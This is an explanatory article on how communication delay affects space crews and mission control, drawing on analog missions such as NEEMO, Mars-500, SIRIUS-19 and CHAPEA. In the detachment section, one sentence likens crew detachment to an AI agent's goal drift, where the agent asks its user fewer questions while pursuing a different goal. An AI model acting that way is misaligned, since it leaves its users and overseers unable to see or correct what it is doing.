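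Waiting also leads people to send the same message twice. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at San Francisco State University, says in the university's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges* that participants in her experiments knew a reply would take ten minutes but didn't keep track of when they had sent the message. After about six minutes, they began to suspect that it hadn't arrived and sent it again, which added to the confusion.

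An answer to the right question may still refer to a situation that has passed. In ESA's *Listening to the past and talking to the future*, Hervé Stevenin, who spoke to an undersea crew for mission control, used the title phrase to describe this. A phrase such as "two minutes ago" becomes ambiguous, because the listener can't tell whether the speaker has allowed for the delay.

Asking someone to repeat a message delays the conversation by at least a full round trip, as in the Deep Space Habitat. ESA reports that on Stevenin's mission, which had a one-way delay of 50 seconds, repeating a message could hold up work for three minutes or more.

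### Routine work and emergencies under water

Stevenin's crew was taking part in NEEMO, a series of NASA missions in Aquarius, an undersea habitat off Key West, Florida. Six people live there for 10 to 18 days and go out in diving gear to practice spacewalks. Two of the six are there to look after the habitat. Rader and colleagues describe seemingly conflicting results about delay from several of these missions.

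The NEEMO 14 crew had a live link to the ground for half of their 14-day mission. In the other half, the one-way delay was 20 minutes and the crew could communicate with the ground only twice a day. The researchers measured over 340 exploration tasks and found little detectable difference between the two conditions in the number of tasks completed, the average time per task or the total time.

This is good evidence that a crew can do planned work without much help, but NEEMO 14 mostly tested infrequent feedback, not delayed conversation. A crew that hears from the ground twice a day has no reason to stop and wait for an answer, and a 20-minute delay hardly matters when the next contact is hours away. Practice may also have helped. Slides by Palinkas, Chou and colleagues, *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, put the low-autonomy tasks on days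 4 and 6 and the high-autonomy tasks on days 10 and 11. The delay probably came in the same half of the mission as the high autonomy, in which case the crew had been working under water for a week before it began.

NEEMO 16 came closer to real conversation, with continuous contact and a one-way delay of 50 seconds. The crew managed all its routine activities, although the delay sometimes made them harder. Private medical conferences went better than expected, partly because the flight surgeon texted a list of questions in advance and the crew member answered them in batches. Unscheduled calls were much less useful. The crew said spoken messages from the ground during simulated spacewalks provided little or no useful information because they arrived at unpredictable moments.

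The same mission included simulated emergencies with one-way delays of five and ten minutes, and communication broke down in both. In the five-minute case, a crew member had supposedly been stung by a lionfish. The flight surgeon sent advice by text, but the crew received none of it because the text link wasn't working with the delay equipment. They were following procedures from their training, which happened to resemble the surgeon's advice, so on the surgeon's delayed video they seemed to be following it.

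For most of the simulation, the surgeon didn't realize this. When the crew asked for advice, their wording was ambiguous, and the surgeon thought they wanted further advice. The crew also gave some inappropriate treatment without reporting it, which the surgeon discovered only from the video. Nobody in the habitat had the job of talking to mission control, so spoken messages collided or went missing.

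The advice was lost because of a technical fault in the text link, not because of the delay, but the delay helps explain why the fault went unnoticed for so long. Silence seemed normal because any reply took ten minutes and the crew was too busy to write. On a live link, a few seconds of silence after an instruction would have raised suspicion.

The fault also weakens a conclusion that researchers drew from the mission. Palinkas and colleagues report that the crew found a five-minute delay equivalent to having no communication: "Whether it was 5 minutes or 20 minutes, we were on our own". But in the lionfish case, the crew had received almost nothing from the surgeon. The researchers checked the logs and found that critical advice would have arrived in time over a working link, though sometimes only just. Five minutes may therefore be close to the longest delay at which advice can help in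 a medical emergency, but these simulations don't show that advice is worthless at that delay.

Even with a perfect link, mission control's advice would have had another weakness, because it was based on what the crew had last been seen doing and didn't allow for what they had done since. Rader and colleagues give a worse example: if a crew reports that it is leaving its habitat, then changes its mind and loses contact, mission control will still believe that everyone is safe.

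### Four delayed tasks on the space station

The most realistic test of delayed conversation took place in orbit. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes a study in which three astronauts and 18 mission support staff did ten tasks, six with the normal link and four with a one-way delay of 50 seconds on voice, text and video. Data from the station's systems still reached the ground as usual.

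The delayed tasks were weekly cleaning, spacesuit maintenance, loading a cargo ship with items for disposal, and replacing broken research equipment. After each task, participants rated performance and communication and described how they felt.

Crew members rated their well-being and the quality of communication significantly lower with the delay, according to Karasinski and colleagues. Participants also associated the delay with stress and frustration. Lawrence Palinkas, who led the study, told the trade site I-Connect007 that tasks took longer and that people became frustrated when they had to ask more questions or clear up a misunderstanding. When communicating, the crew cared most about being understood. One astronaut said the delay affected relationships with ground staff, whom the crew regarded as colleagues and sometimes friends.

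A delay of only 50 seconds caused frustration even during such ordinary work, but the study is too small to show how large the effect is. The well-being results come from 21 sets of ratings by the same three people, who knew when they were working with a delay. The researchers included tasks with every combination of novelty and importance in both conditions. But only the weekly cleaning was done both with and without a delay, so some of the difference could come from the tasks themselves.

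The study may also have missed the worst effects of delay. NASA's operations managers chose the delay and approved the tasks so as not to endanger the station, and the study included four delayed tasks instead of the eight that Palinkas and colleagues had originally planned. The crew completed every task without serious consequences. Afterwards, the astronauts said some tasks involved too little communication to be a useful test, and they wanted to see more complex and urgent work. One suggested delaying messages for a whole day to see how it felt as the crew fell further behind.

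### Slower repairs, but perhaps fewer wrong ones

Researchers can create more demanding situations in a laboratory without risking a space station. Mosier and Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology had students play astronauts and engineers on the *Pioneer*, an imaginary spacecraft returning from Mars. The students sat in small adjoining offices and communicated by voice or text. When the life-support system failed, the astronauts needed information that only the engineer had. They also had to sort asteroid samples and record readings every five minutes, so they couldn't give the repair their full attention.

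Each team did one 90-minute run with a live link and another with a five-minute one-way delay, which left time for at most nine questions and answers in sequence. According to Karasinski and colleagues' summary of Fischer and Mosier's 2014 results, teams took significantly longer to repair the system with the delay, and most of the difference came from teams that communicated by voice. This fits the preference for text on NEEMO.

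In the same experiment, teams with a live link may have made more incorrect repairs than delayed teams, which hints that delay can help. An instant answer may make it easy to try something and ask again if it fails, while a ten-minute wait gives people a reason to think first. Or delayed teams may have made fewer wrong repairs because they attempted fewer repairs overall. Fischer and Mosier offered the finding only as a possibility, and it should be tested separately before anyone uses it to argue for slower supervision.

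### Rules for talking with a delay

Mosier and Fischer derived a set of rules from what the more successful teams did. Participants in NEEMO independently worked out some similar rules, and the astronaut Stan Love presented others at the 2012 meeting that Rader and colleagues summarize. The table combines the main rules.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| A reply could belong to several questions | Label every message with its topic |
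| People resend messages too early | Note the time of sending and the earliest time a reply could arrive |
| An incomplete message leads to more questions | Put all the relevant information in one message |
| A spoken message arrives while the crew is busy | Announce the recipient and topic, then pause for ten seconds |
| "Two minutes ago" is ambiguous | Give the time by an agreed clock |
| The listener doesn't know whether to reply | Say "over" if a reply is needed and "out" if not |

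Love also recommended wording instructions for the moment they arrive, such as telling the crew that it will be time to stop a flow of water when they receive the message. A crew that might want to extend a spacewalk can also ask for permission before the spacewalk starts, so that it isn't waiting for an answer when its time is nearly up.

Mosier and Fischer (2023) tested their own rules in *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay* by having 24 teams of three deal with life-support failures. Some teams learned the rules and had them available during the task, and others did not. The rules led teams to spread related information over several messages less often, and reduced threats to "common ground", the knowledge that both sides share and can rely on when they talk.

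However, the rules didn't reduce the number of miscommunications. A label shows which question a message answers, but it doesn't make an unclear answer clearer. The NEEMO 16 crew's request for medical advice, for example, would have been just as ambiguous with a topic and a time on it.

Crews in simulated missions were more enthusiastic. They mostly followed the rules and considered them important. Karasinski and colleagues report that trained crews rated their communication with mission control about as effective on days with a delay as on days without one, while untrained crews rated it considerably lower on delayed days. NASA now teaches the rules to crews in its simulations.

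These ratings show that the rules make a delay easier to tolerate. They are weaker evidence that messages were understood correctly, because people who have misunderstood each other may not know it. The surgeon on NEEMO 16, for example, would probably have rated the conversation as fairly effective for most of the emergency. The laboratory study avoided this problem by examining the messages themselves, and found a more limited benefit.

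### Messages that got lost and messages that crews ignored

A message may have to pass through several people before it reaches the one who needs it. Tanaka, DeChurch and Contractor (2020) studied such messages in HERA, a sealed habitat at Johnson Space Center where crews simulate long missions. Four out of five messages reached their destination when there was no delay, but only one in five did when the delay was 180 seconds.

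This is the largest effect of delay on communication in any of these studies, but it may rest on very few messages. Karasinski and colleagues report the result only as one out of five against four out of five. If those are the actual counts, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.21, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The result is plausible, since each extra person in the chain could overlook a late message, but it needs to be repeated with more messages.

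Karasinski and colleagues interviewed five former HERA crew members and several researchers, and learned that crews ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or irrelevant to what they were doing. Ignoring such messages is often sensible, but mission control can't easily tell whether a crew has rejected its advice or hasn't seen it. An acknowledgment would help, and participants in several simulations asked for software that would show when someone had read a message.

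### Supervisors under delay

Kintz and Palinkas interviewed the astronauts after the space station study but not the people on the ground, which they list as a limitation. Other research suggests that delay affects supervisors and crews differently. In the simulations that used Mosier and Fischer's rules, controllers said the delay made it harder to assert themselves with the crew. They also complained of crews that did tasks improperly, didn't follow procedures, and then needed time-consuming help, though these complaints seem to be about crews without the training.

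*Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) reports on a 21-day simulated mission in which controllers worked partly with a live link and partly with a one-way delay of 20 minutes. The controllers completed every task with the live link but left 16.7% of the delayed tasks incomplete.

| Measure | Live link | 20-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
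| Routine tasks left incomplete | 0% | 12.5% |
| Unexpected tasks left incomplete | 0% | 33.3% |
| Task record forms with errors | 1 | 6 |
| Workload rating, routine tasks | 34.00 | 38.64 |
| Workload rating, unexpected tasks | 52.78 | 58.72 |

The delay raised workload ratings by about five or six points, whereas an unexpected problem raised them by about 20. Controllers also reported more stress during unexpected tasks, but the delay did not significantly affect their stress. The crew couldn't tell when controllers were under more stress, so people being supervised might not make allowances for a supervisor who is struggling.

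These results are in the expected direction, but the study was exploratory and apparently small. The percentages could come from as few as 24 delayed routine tasks, three of them incomplete, and six delayed unexpected tasks, two of them incomplete. If those were the actual counts, one more unfinished unexpected task would have raised the incomplete share of that group from 33% to 50%.

A longer delay isn't always harder on supervisors. In BASALT, a NASA project that simulated Mars exploration on lava fields, pairs of explorers collected rock samples while two crewmates in a habitat supported them over a live link. Scientists in a support center could follow and advise them only after a delay. *Developing Intra-EVA Science Support Team Practices for a Human Mission to Mars* (Payler et al., 2019) describes daily excursions of about four hours with one-way delays of 5 or 15 minutes.

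The scientists' decisions were more "frantic" with the five-minute delay and more "measured" with the longer one. In *Tactical Scientific Decision-Making during Crewed Astrobiology Mars Missions*, Stevens, Kobs Nawotniak and colleagues (2019) relate this to how much the scientists thought they could influence. At five minutes, the scientists felt well connected to the explorers and rushed to advise them in time, whereas at the longer delay they accepted that they could change less.

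The schedule helps explain this, because each excursion visited two or three sites, which leaves at most 80 minutes per site if there are three. That is enough for eight round trips at a five-minute delay but only two at 15 minutes. At the shorter delay, scientists therefore have to decide more often whether to intervene, and they have less time for each decision. During later NEEMO missions, scientists similarly said that they needed better tools to respond within five minutes than within ten.

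Stevens and colleagues conclude that scientists on Earth can still improve an excursion under a Mars delay if they plan it well and have suitable tools. One such tool was a "dynamic leaderboard", a ranking of possible samples that the scientists updated as they learned more. The explorers could use the latest ranking whenever they were ready to collect, so nobody had to time a message to reach them at the right moment. The comparison concerned how the scientists worked, so it isn't clear whether the calmer approach led to better decisions.

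Knowing the people at the other end may also help. Krausman's *Understanding the Impact of Communication Delays on Distributed Team Interaction* (2019), a laboratory study of teams separated by delay, found that teams whose members knew each other had more trust at every level of delay. The people Karasinski and colleagues interviewed also thought that relationships formed before a mission made delays easier to handle. But familiar teams may trust each other more in any conditions, so this doesn't show that familiarity protects against delay in particular.

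### Fifteen studies in about 20 years

In a 2025 review, Karasinski and colleagues coded 52 studies from 48 papers and identified 15 that were relevant to spaceflight and focused on delay. Eleven measured the effects of delay, and four tested ways to reduce them.

The 15 papers are not all independent of one another. Fischer and Mosier wrote five of them. Two papers come from the Deep Space Habitat experiment, and two come from BASALT. Only the space station study took place in space.

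The review concludes that delay mostly increases risk, by harming performance, well-being and relations between teams, and that the largest effect measured so far is greater time pressure. Delay does the most harm to tasks that need a lot of back-and-forth. This may explain why the NEEMO results differ, since the crew of NEEMO 14 could do most of its work from a plan and the crews in the emergencies could not. The interviews also indicate that people overestimate how well they will cope with a delay.

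It is much less clear how the harm grows as the delay gets longer. A laboratory study by Armstead and Henning (2007) found that performance got progressively worse as delays increased. But Hurst and colleagues (2015) found that an expert could guide beginners through an ultrasound scan just as well with a delay of 2.5 seconds, and an early comparison in BASALT found almost no difference between delays of five and ten minutes. These studies used such different tasks that we can't combine their results into one curve.

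NEEMO 15 was meant to measure that curve with a single crew, using delays of 30 seconds, then 1, 5, 7, 10 and 20 minutes. Bad weather ended the tests after two of the 12 planned tasks, one with no delay and one with a 30-second delay. The 2025 review still lists direct comparisons of different delays, including no delay, among the main gaps in the research.

The gap is widest for the Moon. In an earlier stage of the review, Parisi and colleagues found only one experiment with a delay in the lunar range, and it concerned air traffic control. Controllers found a five-second delay in talking to the pilots of uncrewed aircraft less acceptable than a one-second delay. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* describes a more relevant experiment that NASA researchers were planning in early 2025. Pairs of participants, one acting as an astronaut and the other as a flight controller, would do the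 same kind of task with delays of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds.

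## Crews isolated for months: Mars-105, Mars-500 and SIRIUS-19

Most of these experiments exposed crews to delay for only hours or days, which is too short to show whether their relationship with mission control changes over a long mission. People who had lived or worked with delay told Karasinski and colleagues that its effects build up over time and that it weakens the bond between crew and ground. Psychologists call one such change detachment, in which isolated crews tend to tell mission control less, resist its advice and decide by their own priorities.

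The main evidence comes from the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow, where crews have lived in sealed chambers for months. Its missions with a long period of delayed communication include Mars-105, Mars-500 and SIRIUS-19.

| | Mars-105 | Mars-500 | SIRIUS-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2009 | 2010–2011 | 2019 |
| Crew | 6 men | 6 men | 3 women and 3 men |
| Length | 105 days | 520 days | 120 days |
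| Delay | 40 minutes | Varied, up to 12 minutes one-way | 5 minutes one-way |
| Live contact | First 10 weeks | First and last weeks | First and last 10 days |

### Mars-105: autonomy and delay together

For the first ten weeks of Mars-105, mission control wrote the crew's work schedule and talked to them over a live link. For the last five weeks, the six men planned and revised their own schedule, and mission control communicated with them on a delay. Kanas, Harris and colleagues (2010) report a 40-minute delay in *High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy during a 105-day Mars Simulation Mission*. This is presumably the wait for a reply, since 40 minutes each way would be nearly twice the longest one-way delay between Earth and Mars.

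Every week, the crew and 18 people in the simulated mission control filled in questionnaires about their mood, the atmosphere in their group, their freedom at work and their performance. When the crew had more autonomy, they reported better moods and more self-direction. They achieved the mission's goals, and Kanas and colleagues saw no adverse effects.

Results differed by nationality in ways the averages don't show. In the last five weeks, the four Russians' performance scores rose on all four measures while the two Europeans' scores fell on all four, so overall performance stayed about the same. Negative moods increased among the Europeans, whereas the Russians' moods stayed the same or improved slightly. The Russians reported a greater rise in work pressure, although they felt less of it overall. Culture might explain these differences, but with only two Europeans, the two men's individual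 personalities might also explain them.

The controllers reported more anxiety in the last five weeks and more confusion about their role, which had included planning the crew's days. *High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments* reports a similar pattern across several simulations, including this one. Crews generally had better moods and were more creative when they had more autonomy, while controllers were somewhat confused about their role.

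Mars-105 can't show whether autonomy or delay caused these changes, because both began at the same time. Karasinski and colleagues make this criticism of the crew's results, and it applies equally to the controllers' results. The crew might have enjoyed planning their own work and disliked the delay, or they might have liked both. Some people interviewed for the 2025 review said that delay had reduced distractions and micromanagement, but others reported severe loneliness.

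The five weeks of autonomy also ran from day 71 to the end of the mission, and people may cheer up when they are about to go home, regardless of who plans their work. To separate the effects of autonomy, delay and time, researchers would need some crews that planned their own work and had a live link to mission control, and others that followed mission control's schedule and had a delayed link. Some crews would also need to have autonomy or delay at the start of the mission.

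In the mission that Diamond and colleagues studied, a 20-minute delay did not significantly affect the controllers' stress. If that holds more widely, the loss of their planning role may have worried the Mars-105 controllers more than the delay did. But this is little more than a guess, because the two studies had different people, tasks and questionnaires.

### Mars-500: a changing delay and a week of silence

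Mars-105 was a trial run for Mars-500, in which three Russians, two Europeans and a Chinese crew member spent 520 days on a simulated trip to Mars and back. Messages between the crew and mission control were delayed by up to 12 minutes each way, depending on the simulated spacecraft's position. Gushin, Shved and colleagues (2012) write in *Crew-MC interaction during communication delay in MARS-500* that the delay lasted from day 35 to day 490. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) give day 54 to day 470 in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*. Either way, the crew had live contact for at most the first eight weeks and the last seven.

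The telephone was off during the delay, so both sides recorded video messages on laptops. Gushin and colleagues report that the crew and controllers settled everything important this way, from schedules to experiments, and used written messages mainly to confirm it. Recording a video was quicker than writing, and the crew could point the camera at equipment instead of describing it. They could also show that they were annoyed. They preferred e-mail for family and friends because it was more private.

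This qualifies the preference for text in the shorter experiments, because people can also watch a recorded video when they have time and replay it.

On April 18, 2011, about day 320, a simulated solar storm cut off the Mars-500 crew's contact for a week. According to ESA's *Total isolation for Mars500* (2011), they received no messages, letters or news, and the telemedicine system was off. Only an emergency link and the safety cameras worked. The six men planned their own days and managed well. ESA compares the week to a holiday from the usual tight control.

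Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues at the institute report in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (2021) that mistrust developed between the crew and mission control, especially during and after the blackout. When the crew couldn't quickly check an opinion with the ground, they acted on assumptions about what the controllers knew and wanted. The controllers likewise acted on assumptions about the crew, and both sides grew more dissatisfied with their communication.

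These accounts are compatible, because a crew can enjoy a week of freedom and still come back to controllers who understand the situation differently. The flight surgeon on NEEMO 16 had a similar problem, but only during one simulated emergency. Supolkina and colleagues don't report how often the mistrust occurred, and they attribute it to slow confirmation in general as well as to the blackout, so we can't tell how much a week of silence added to the effect of several months of delay.

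Gushin and colleagues call the blackout "sudden", but ESA reports that the crew knew about it in advance. If ESA is right, the mistrust developed even though the crew had some warning, as a real crew would before a solar conjunction.

### Conflicts with mission control and within the crew

Each Mars-500 crew member reported once a week whether he had been in conflict with a crewmate or with mission control. Basner and colleagues collected all 444 questionnaires. The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight among themselves.

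These figures are best read as counts of weeks with a conflict, since a month-long quarrel would count four times. Read that way, the men reported a conflict with mission control in about 9% of their weeks and with a crewmate in about 2%.

Two of the six men reported 85% of the conflicts, one 51% and the other 34%. These percentages match 21 and 14 of the 41 conflicts with mission control, which would leave six for the other four men. The same two had the highest ratings of stress and physical exhaustion. One of them was also the only man to report symptoms of depression often. He had scored by far the lowest on a test of how much people present themselves in a flattering light, so the others may have been calmer or just less willing to admit to problems.

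Stable differences between the six men accounted for over half of the variation in the crew's ratings, which is another reason to interpret the two Europeans' scores in Mars-105 cautiously.

Conflicts with mission control were most common around the simulated landing on Mars. There were 23 before the landing month (2.8 per 30 days) and 12 after it (1.5 per 30 days), which leaves six for the month itself. The rate after the landing month was roughly half the rate before it, even though the later period included the blackout. We would expect the rate to have risen if delay steadily worsened the relationship.

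The fall doesn't show that relations improved. People who talk less have fewer chances to quarrel. The crew also rated their workload highest in the first quarter of the mission, so they may have had less to argue about later.

One theory is that crews clash with mission control because they redirect feelings that come from living together. *Living on the edge* describes detachment this way, with the crew directing its accumulated negative emotions at mission control until its members share a resistance to mission control's advice. This could explain why the crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another, but a simpler explanation is that mission control gave the orders. If redirected tension were the cause, conflicts with mission control should rise when tension within the crew does, but the crew reported only eight conflicts with one another, which is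 too few to test this.

Other crews have had worse conflicts among themselves. Basner and colleagues mention SFINCSS-99, an earlier simulation in Moscow, in which one person left on day 63, probably because of a conflict between crew members at a New Year's celebration. Unlike the Mars-500 crew, those crews hadn't trained together.

### Skylab 4: a dispute under close supervision

A crew can fall out with mission control even when communication isn't delayed. In November 1973, three astronauts arrived at Skylab, the first American space station, for an 84-day mission. They could talk to the ground live, though only for about ten minutes at a time as they passed over a tracking station. NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 “Strike” in Space* explains that planners gave them a full schedule from the start, without the usual time to adjust to weightlessness, and had also added medical experiments,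 more exercise and observations of a comet. The astronauts fell behind and repeatedly asked for a lighter schedule, but mission control didn't act on their requests for several weeks.

On December 27, commander Gerald Carr asked for an assessment of the crew's work and a discussion. Three days later, the crew and the ground aired their complaints over three consecutive tracking stations. The crew asked for protected days off, time to set up between tasks and fewer activities around bedtime. Productivity rose afterwards, and the crew did more science than planned.

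Popular accounts describe this dispute as a strike. The journalist Henry Cooper wrote in 1976 that the crew had stopped working for a day, and a 1980 Harvard Business School case study added that they had turned off the radio on December 27. The transcripts show that they worked that day, including seven and a half hours of observations of the Sun. NASA's history suggests that the legend may have come from a planned day off on December 26 and routine gaps in radio coverage. Astronaut Ed Gibson told the BBC's *Skylab* that the crew had missed contact by mistake and that the news media had seized on the word "strike". But NASA found no mention of a strike in newspapers or trade journals from December 1973, so he may be remembering later coverage.

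Signals reached Skylab in a fraction of a second, but the crew waited weeks for a useful answer about their workload. In the earlier formula for how long an error goes uncorrected, nearly all of that delay was the supervisor's decision time. Some of the 41 conflicts in Mars-500 may also have been about the work itself, in which case they would have happened over a live link too.

### SIRIUS-19: fewer calls even without a delay

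SIRIUS-19 used the same Moscow chambers as Mars-500 to simulate a mission to the Moon, with a landing halfway through. It gives the clearest figures on how communication changes. Supolkina and colleagues counted the crew's messages and sorted the statements in them into more than 20 categories, such as problems, requests, humor and confrontation.

The crew could telephone mission control without delay only in the first and last ten days. The two periods were very different.

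| | First 10 days | Last 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 320 | 34 |
| Total length | 11 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Average length | About 2 minutes | About 2¼ minutes |

The number of calls fell by almost 90%, but their length didn't drop. The link was live in both periods, so a delay during the calls can't explain the fall. The earlier delay may still have had a lasting effect, because the crew had spent three months getting used to working without the telephone. The first ten days were also unusual, because a crew that has just moved in has many questions about its equipment and routines.

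The number of video messages the crew sent also fell, from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week by the end. Much of what remained was routine, because the total includes recordings for the planning conferences every morning and evening. If each of the six people recorded one message per conference, those recordings would make up 84 messages a week, and the crew's other messages would have fallen by about 70%, from 116 a week to between 31 and 36.

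Still, the crew sent 2,399 video messages over the whole mission and received 1,047. Mission control sent the crew 1,035 written messages, usually formal instructions, and received 145.

The crew also talked less about problems, made fewer requests and mentioned time less often. Contact rose again only in the ninth and tenth weeks, when four of the six crew members simulated a six-day landing on the Moon. The Mars-500 crew had likewise sent more messages around its landing.

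Supolkina and colleagues also analyzed faces and voices, with less consistent results. Over the mission, three people's expressions became more neutral, one person showed more negative emotion, another showed more joy, and the sixth hardly changed. The crew's voices became higher and more tense around days 8 to 12, which the researchers link to the start of the delay, but the delay began on day 11, so it can't have caused the first part of that rise.

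### Why the crews said less

Supolkina and colleagues conclude that SIRIUS-19 confirms the detachment they saw in Mars-500. They also suggest other explanations for the fall in communication, including growing skill, fatigue and a slump in the third quarter of a mission.

| Explanation | What we would expect | What the missions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Detachment | The crew keeps problems to itself and resists advice, even when it needs the ground | Fewer mentions of problems, but no count of problems withheld or advice rejected |
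| Growing skill | Fewer questions about familiar work, and more when a new task begins | More contact during both landings |
| Fatigue | Less activity of every kind, and more tiredness | Less movement and more sleep in Mars-500, but no clear rise in reported fatigue |
| Third-quarter slump | A low point after the middle, then a recovery | More contact early in the third quarter of SIRIUS-19, and no recovery at the end |

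The explanation that fits worst is the third-quarter slump, in which morale drops after the halfway point, when people see how much time is left, and recovers as the end approaches. In SIRIUS-19, the third quarter ran from day 61 to day 90. The increase in contact around the landing came mostly in the first ten days of that quarter, and the number of messages stayed low in the final weeks, when it should have recovered. Basner and colleagues looked for a third-quarter effect in Mars-500 and found none in any of their measures.

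The evidence for fatigue is mixed. Russian researchers use the term asthenization for a gradual mental exhaustion, and Supolkina and colleagues think it may have made the crews less communicative. The Mars-500 crew moved less and slept more as the mission went on. But their average rating of mental fatigue barely changed, from 20.0 out of 100 in the first quarter to 19.3 in the last, and physical exhaustion fell from 23.4 to 18.0. One man, however, slept less and less, and made most of the crew's errors on a test of alertness. In SIRIUS-19, voices were higher-pitched in the evening than in the morning from the second month on, which may be a sign of tiredness.

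The crews' growing skill explains most of what the researchers counted. A crew that knows its equipment has fewer problems to report and fewer requests to make, though a landing brings new problems and requests. Supolkina and colleagues add that crews in a simulation mostly repeat standard operations and do less technical maintenance than crews in space, so they would run out of questions sooner. The Mars-500 crew also rated their workload about a quarter lower after the first part of the mission, which would have left them less to discuss regardless of how they felt about mission control.

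Detachment is harder to judge because telling mission control less is part of its definition. A fall in the number of messages therefore shows that detachment happened but not why. The distinctive claim is that a crew will withhold information that mission control needs, or reject advice that the crew should take. For SIRIUS-19, Supolkina and colleagues report how often the crew mentioned problems but not how many problems there were, so a drop by half could mean that there were half as many problems or that the crew left half of them unreported.

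The best evidence that more than skill was involved comes from Mars-500. Supolkina and colleagues write, again without giving numbers, that the crew learned to solve problems without harming the mission and then reported fewer of them. As a result, mission control sometimes didn't understand what was happening on board, made poorer decisions and could give little practical advice. If this is right, skill and detachment may be stages of one process, in which a crew stops asking for help because it can manage, and mission control then becomes less useful because the crew tells it less.

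Evidence from SIRIUS-19 is mixed on whether a crew grows closer as it detaches from the ground. A score for how willing people were to work together rose from 0.56 on day 18 to 0.67 by day 36 and stayed there, and people came to describe their crewmates as more similar to themselves. But the score for spending free time together fell from 0.78 to 0.56 after the landing had split the crew.

A better test would give a crew the same kinds of problems early and late in a mission, including some that they couldn't solve alone. NASA planted such faults in the Deep Space Habitat. A skilled crew should still report the problems it can't solve, while a detached crew would report fewer of those too. A tired crew would probably also be slower to notice them. The same kind of test could help with goal drift, an AI agent's gradual departure from its instructed goal. An agent that asks the user fewer questions,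 too, might have become more competent or might be pursuing a different goal.

### Separating time from delay

None of these missions had a comparison crew that lived in the same chambers for as long without a delay, so we don't know whether such a crew would also have made fewer calls. Karasinski and colleagues list separating the effects of delay from other influences as one of the main gaps in the research.

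Two studies suggest that time into the mission matters more than communication delay. Fischer and Mosier (2020) studied the relationship between crew and ground in the Moscow facility. According to the 2025 review's summary, delay had little effect on how united the crew felt with mission control, but that feeling may have declined as the mission went on, especially after the midpoint.

Bell, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress in spaceflight*, used more data. They combined SIRIUS-19 with the 240-day SIRIUS-21 mission in the same facility and 13 missions of 45 days in NASA's HERA habitat. In total, 64 people rated how much support they felt they received. In most of the missions, they rated their crewmates, their family and friends, the public and the organization running the simulation separately. Each score could range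 from 6 to 42.

The HERA missions are useful because the delay rose to five minutes in the middle and then fell again. A late day could therefore have a short delay, which lets a statistical model estimate the effects of time and delay separately. By the model's estimates, support from the organization fell by 0.032 points a day, and each minute of delay lowered support from all sources by another 0.18 points:

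- 120 days of isolation: 120 × 0.032 ≈ 3.8 points
- a five-minute delay: 5 × 0.18 ≈ 0.9 points

Over a mission as long as SIRIUS-19, the passage of time would reduce the crew's sense of support from the ground about four times as much as the communication delay would. Their sense of support from crewmates would fall by only about 1.7 points in the same period. Crew members felt that the ground helped them less and less, but they continued to rely on each other.

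These estimates are rough. Only the 12 people in the two SIRIUS missions stayed longer than 45 days, and they spent nearly all that time with the same five-minute delay, so the model's estimate of the effect of delay comes mostly from shorter missions. In a simpler model that averaged all kinds of support, the effect of delay wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.17). The longest delay was five minutes, and a crew at Mars would usually face three or four times that. Feeling unsupported also differs from withholding information, although a crew that expects little help has less reason to ask for it.

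One episode in SIRIUS-21 suggests that such a decline is reversible. Between days 74 and 76, the crew reported trouble with a computer server, and mission control fixed it. Around day 80, the crew's rating of support from the organization went up. Bell and colleagues think the repair may have been the reason. If so, a crew can regain confidence in mission control when it gives useful help, even with a delay, though this is only one incident.

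### HI-SEAS and CHAPEA

American simulations have used longer delays than SIRIUS. *Crew self-organization and group-living habits* (Heinicke, Poulet and colleagues, 2021) covers a series of three missions at HI-SEAS, a simulated Mars habitat in Hawaii. The missions lasted 4, 8 and 12 months, and the series ended in 2016. Each crew had six volunteers, almost complete autonomy and a 20-minute communication delay. HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy* describes a plan to study an eight-month crew as it moved between low and high autonomy. If the delay stayed the same throughout, this design could separate the effects of autonomy from those of delay, which Mars-105 couldn't do.

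NASA's CHAPEA missions come closest to the communication delays of a real Mars mission. Each puts four people in a habitat in Houston for 378 days, with one-way delays of up to about 22 minutes and a two-week blackout near the middle. The second crew came out on October 31, 2026. Loggins (2026) notes in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* that they had no live calls with family or friends during the mission.

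NASA's podcast episode *CHAPEA 2* (2026) includes recordings that the crew made during and after their blackout. Medical officer Ellen Ellis said they normally dealt with the delay by asking most questions in advance. When something couldn't wait, which was rare, they chose a course of action and told mission control what they were doing. During the blackout, they expected no direction at all, and this changed how they behaved.

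Their main change was to take fewer risks. They made no spacewalks, partly because an accident could end weeks before NASA heard about it. Instead, they did science, maintenance and training. Trash piled up in the airlock because they couldn't take it outside. When a pump failed in the system that watered their pepper plants, they replaced it with a spare. Flight engineer James Spicer said the two weeks hadn't been terrible, since the crew could set its own schedule.

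By the time contact resumed, two weeks of data had built up on both sides, and sending it all at once would have blocked the link again. The crew wrote a procedure for sending the most important files first, and mission control had to decide what the crew needed soonest. Science officer Matthew Montgomery said the return to normal work was so abrupt that it "almost felt like the loss of signal didn't happen".

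The CHAPEA crew's account is more positive than the mistrust in Mars-500. It may have helped that the crew and controllers had agreed beforehand when contact would stop, and that mission control had sent extra instructions and materials. But the crew made these public recordings during the mission, and might not have wanted to complain about mission control on its own podcast.

A crew might also report less because it is being selective. Nathan Jones, the medical officer on the first CHAPEA mission, told NASA that the crew had to decide which observations were essential, so as not to overload people or waste the limited link to Earth. A drop in messages could therefore reflect good discipline. In Texas Standard's *Back on ‘Earth’*, a NASA researcher said after the mission that the team was still looking at the data and hoped to learn when crews need support and when they ask for it.

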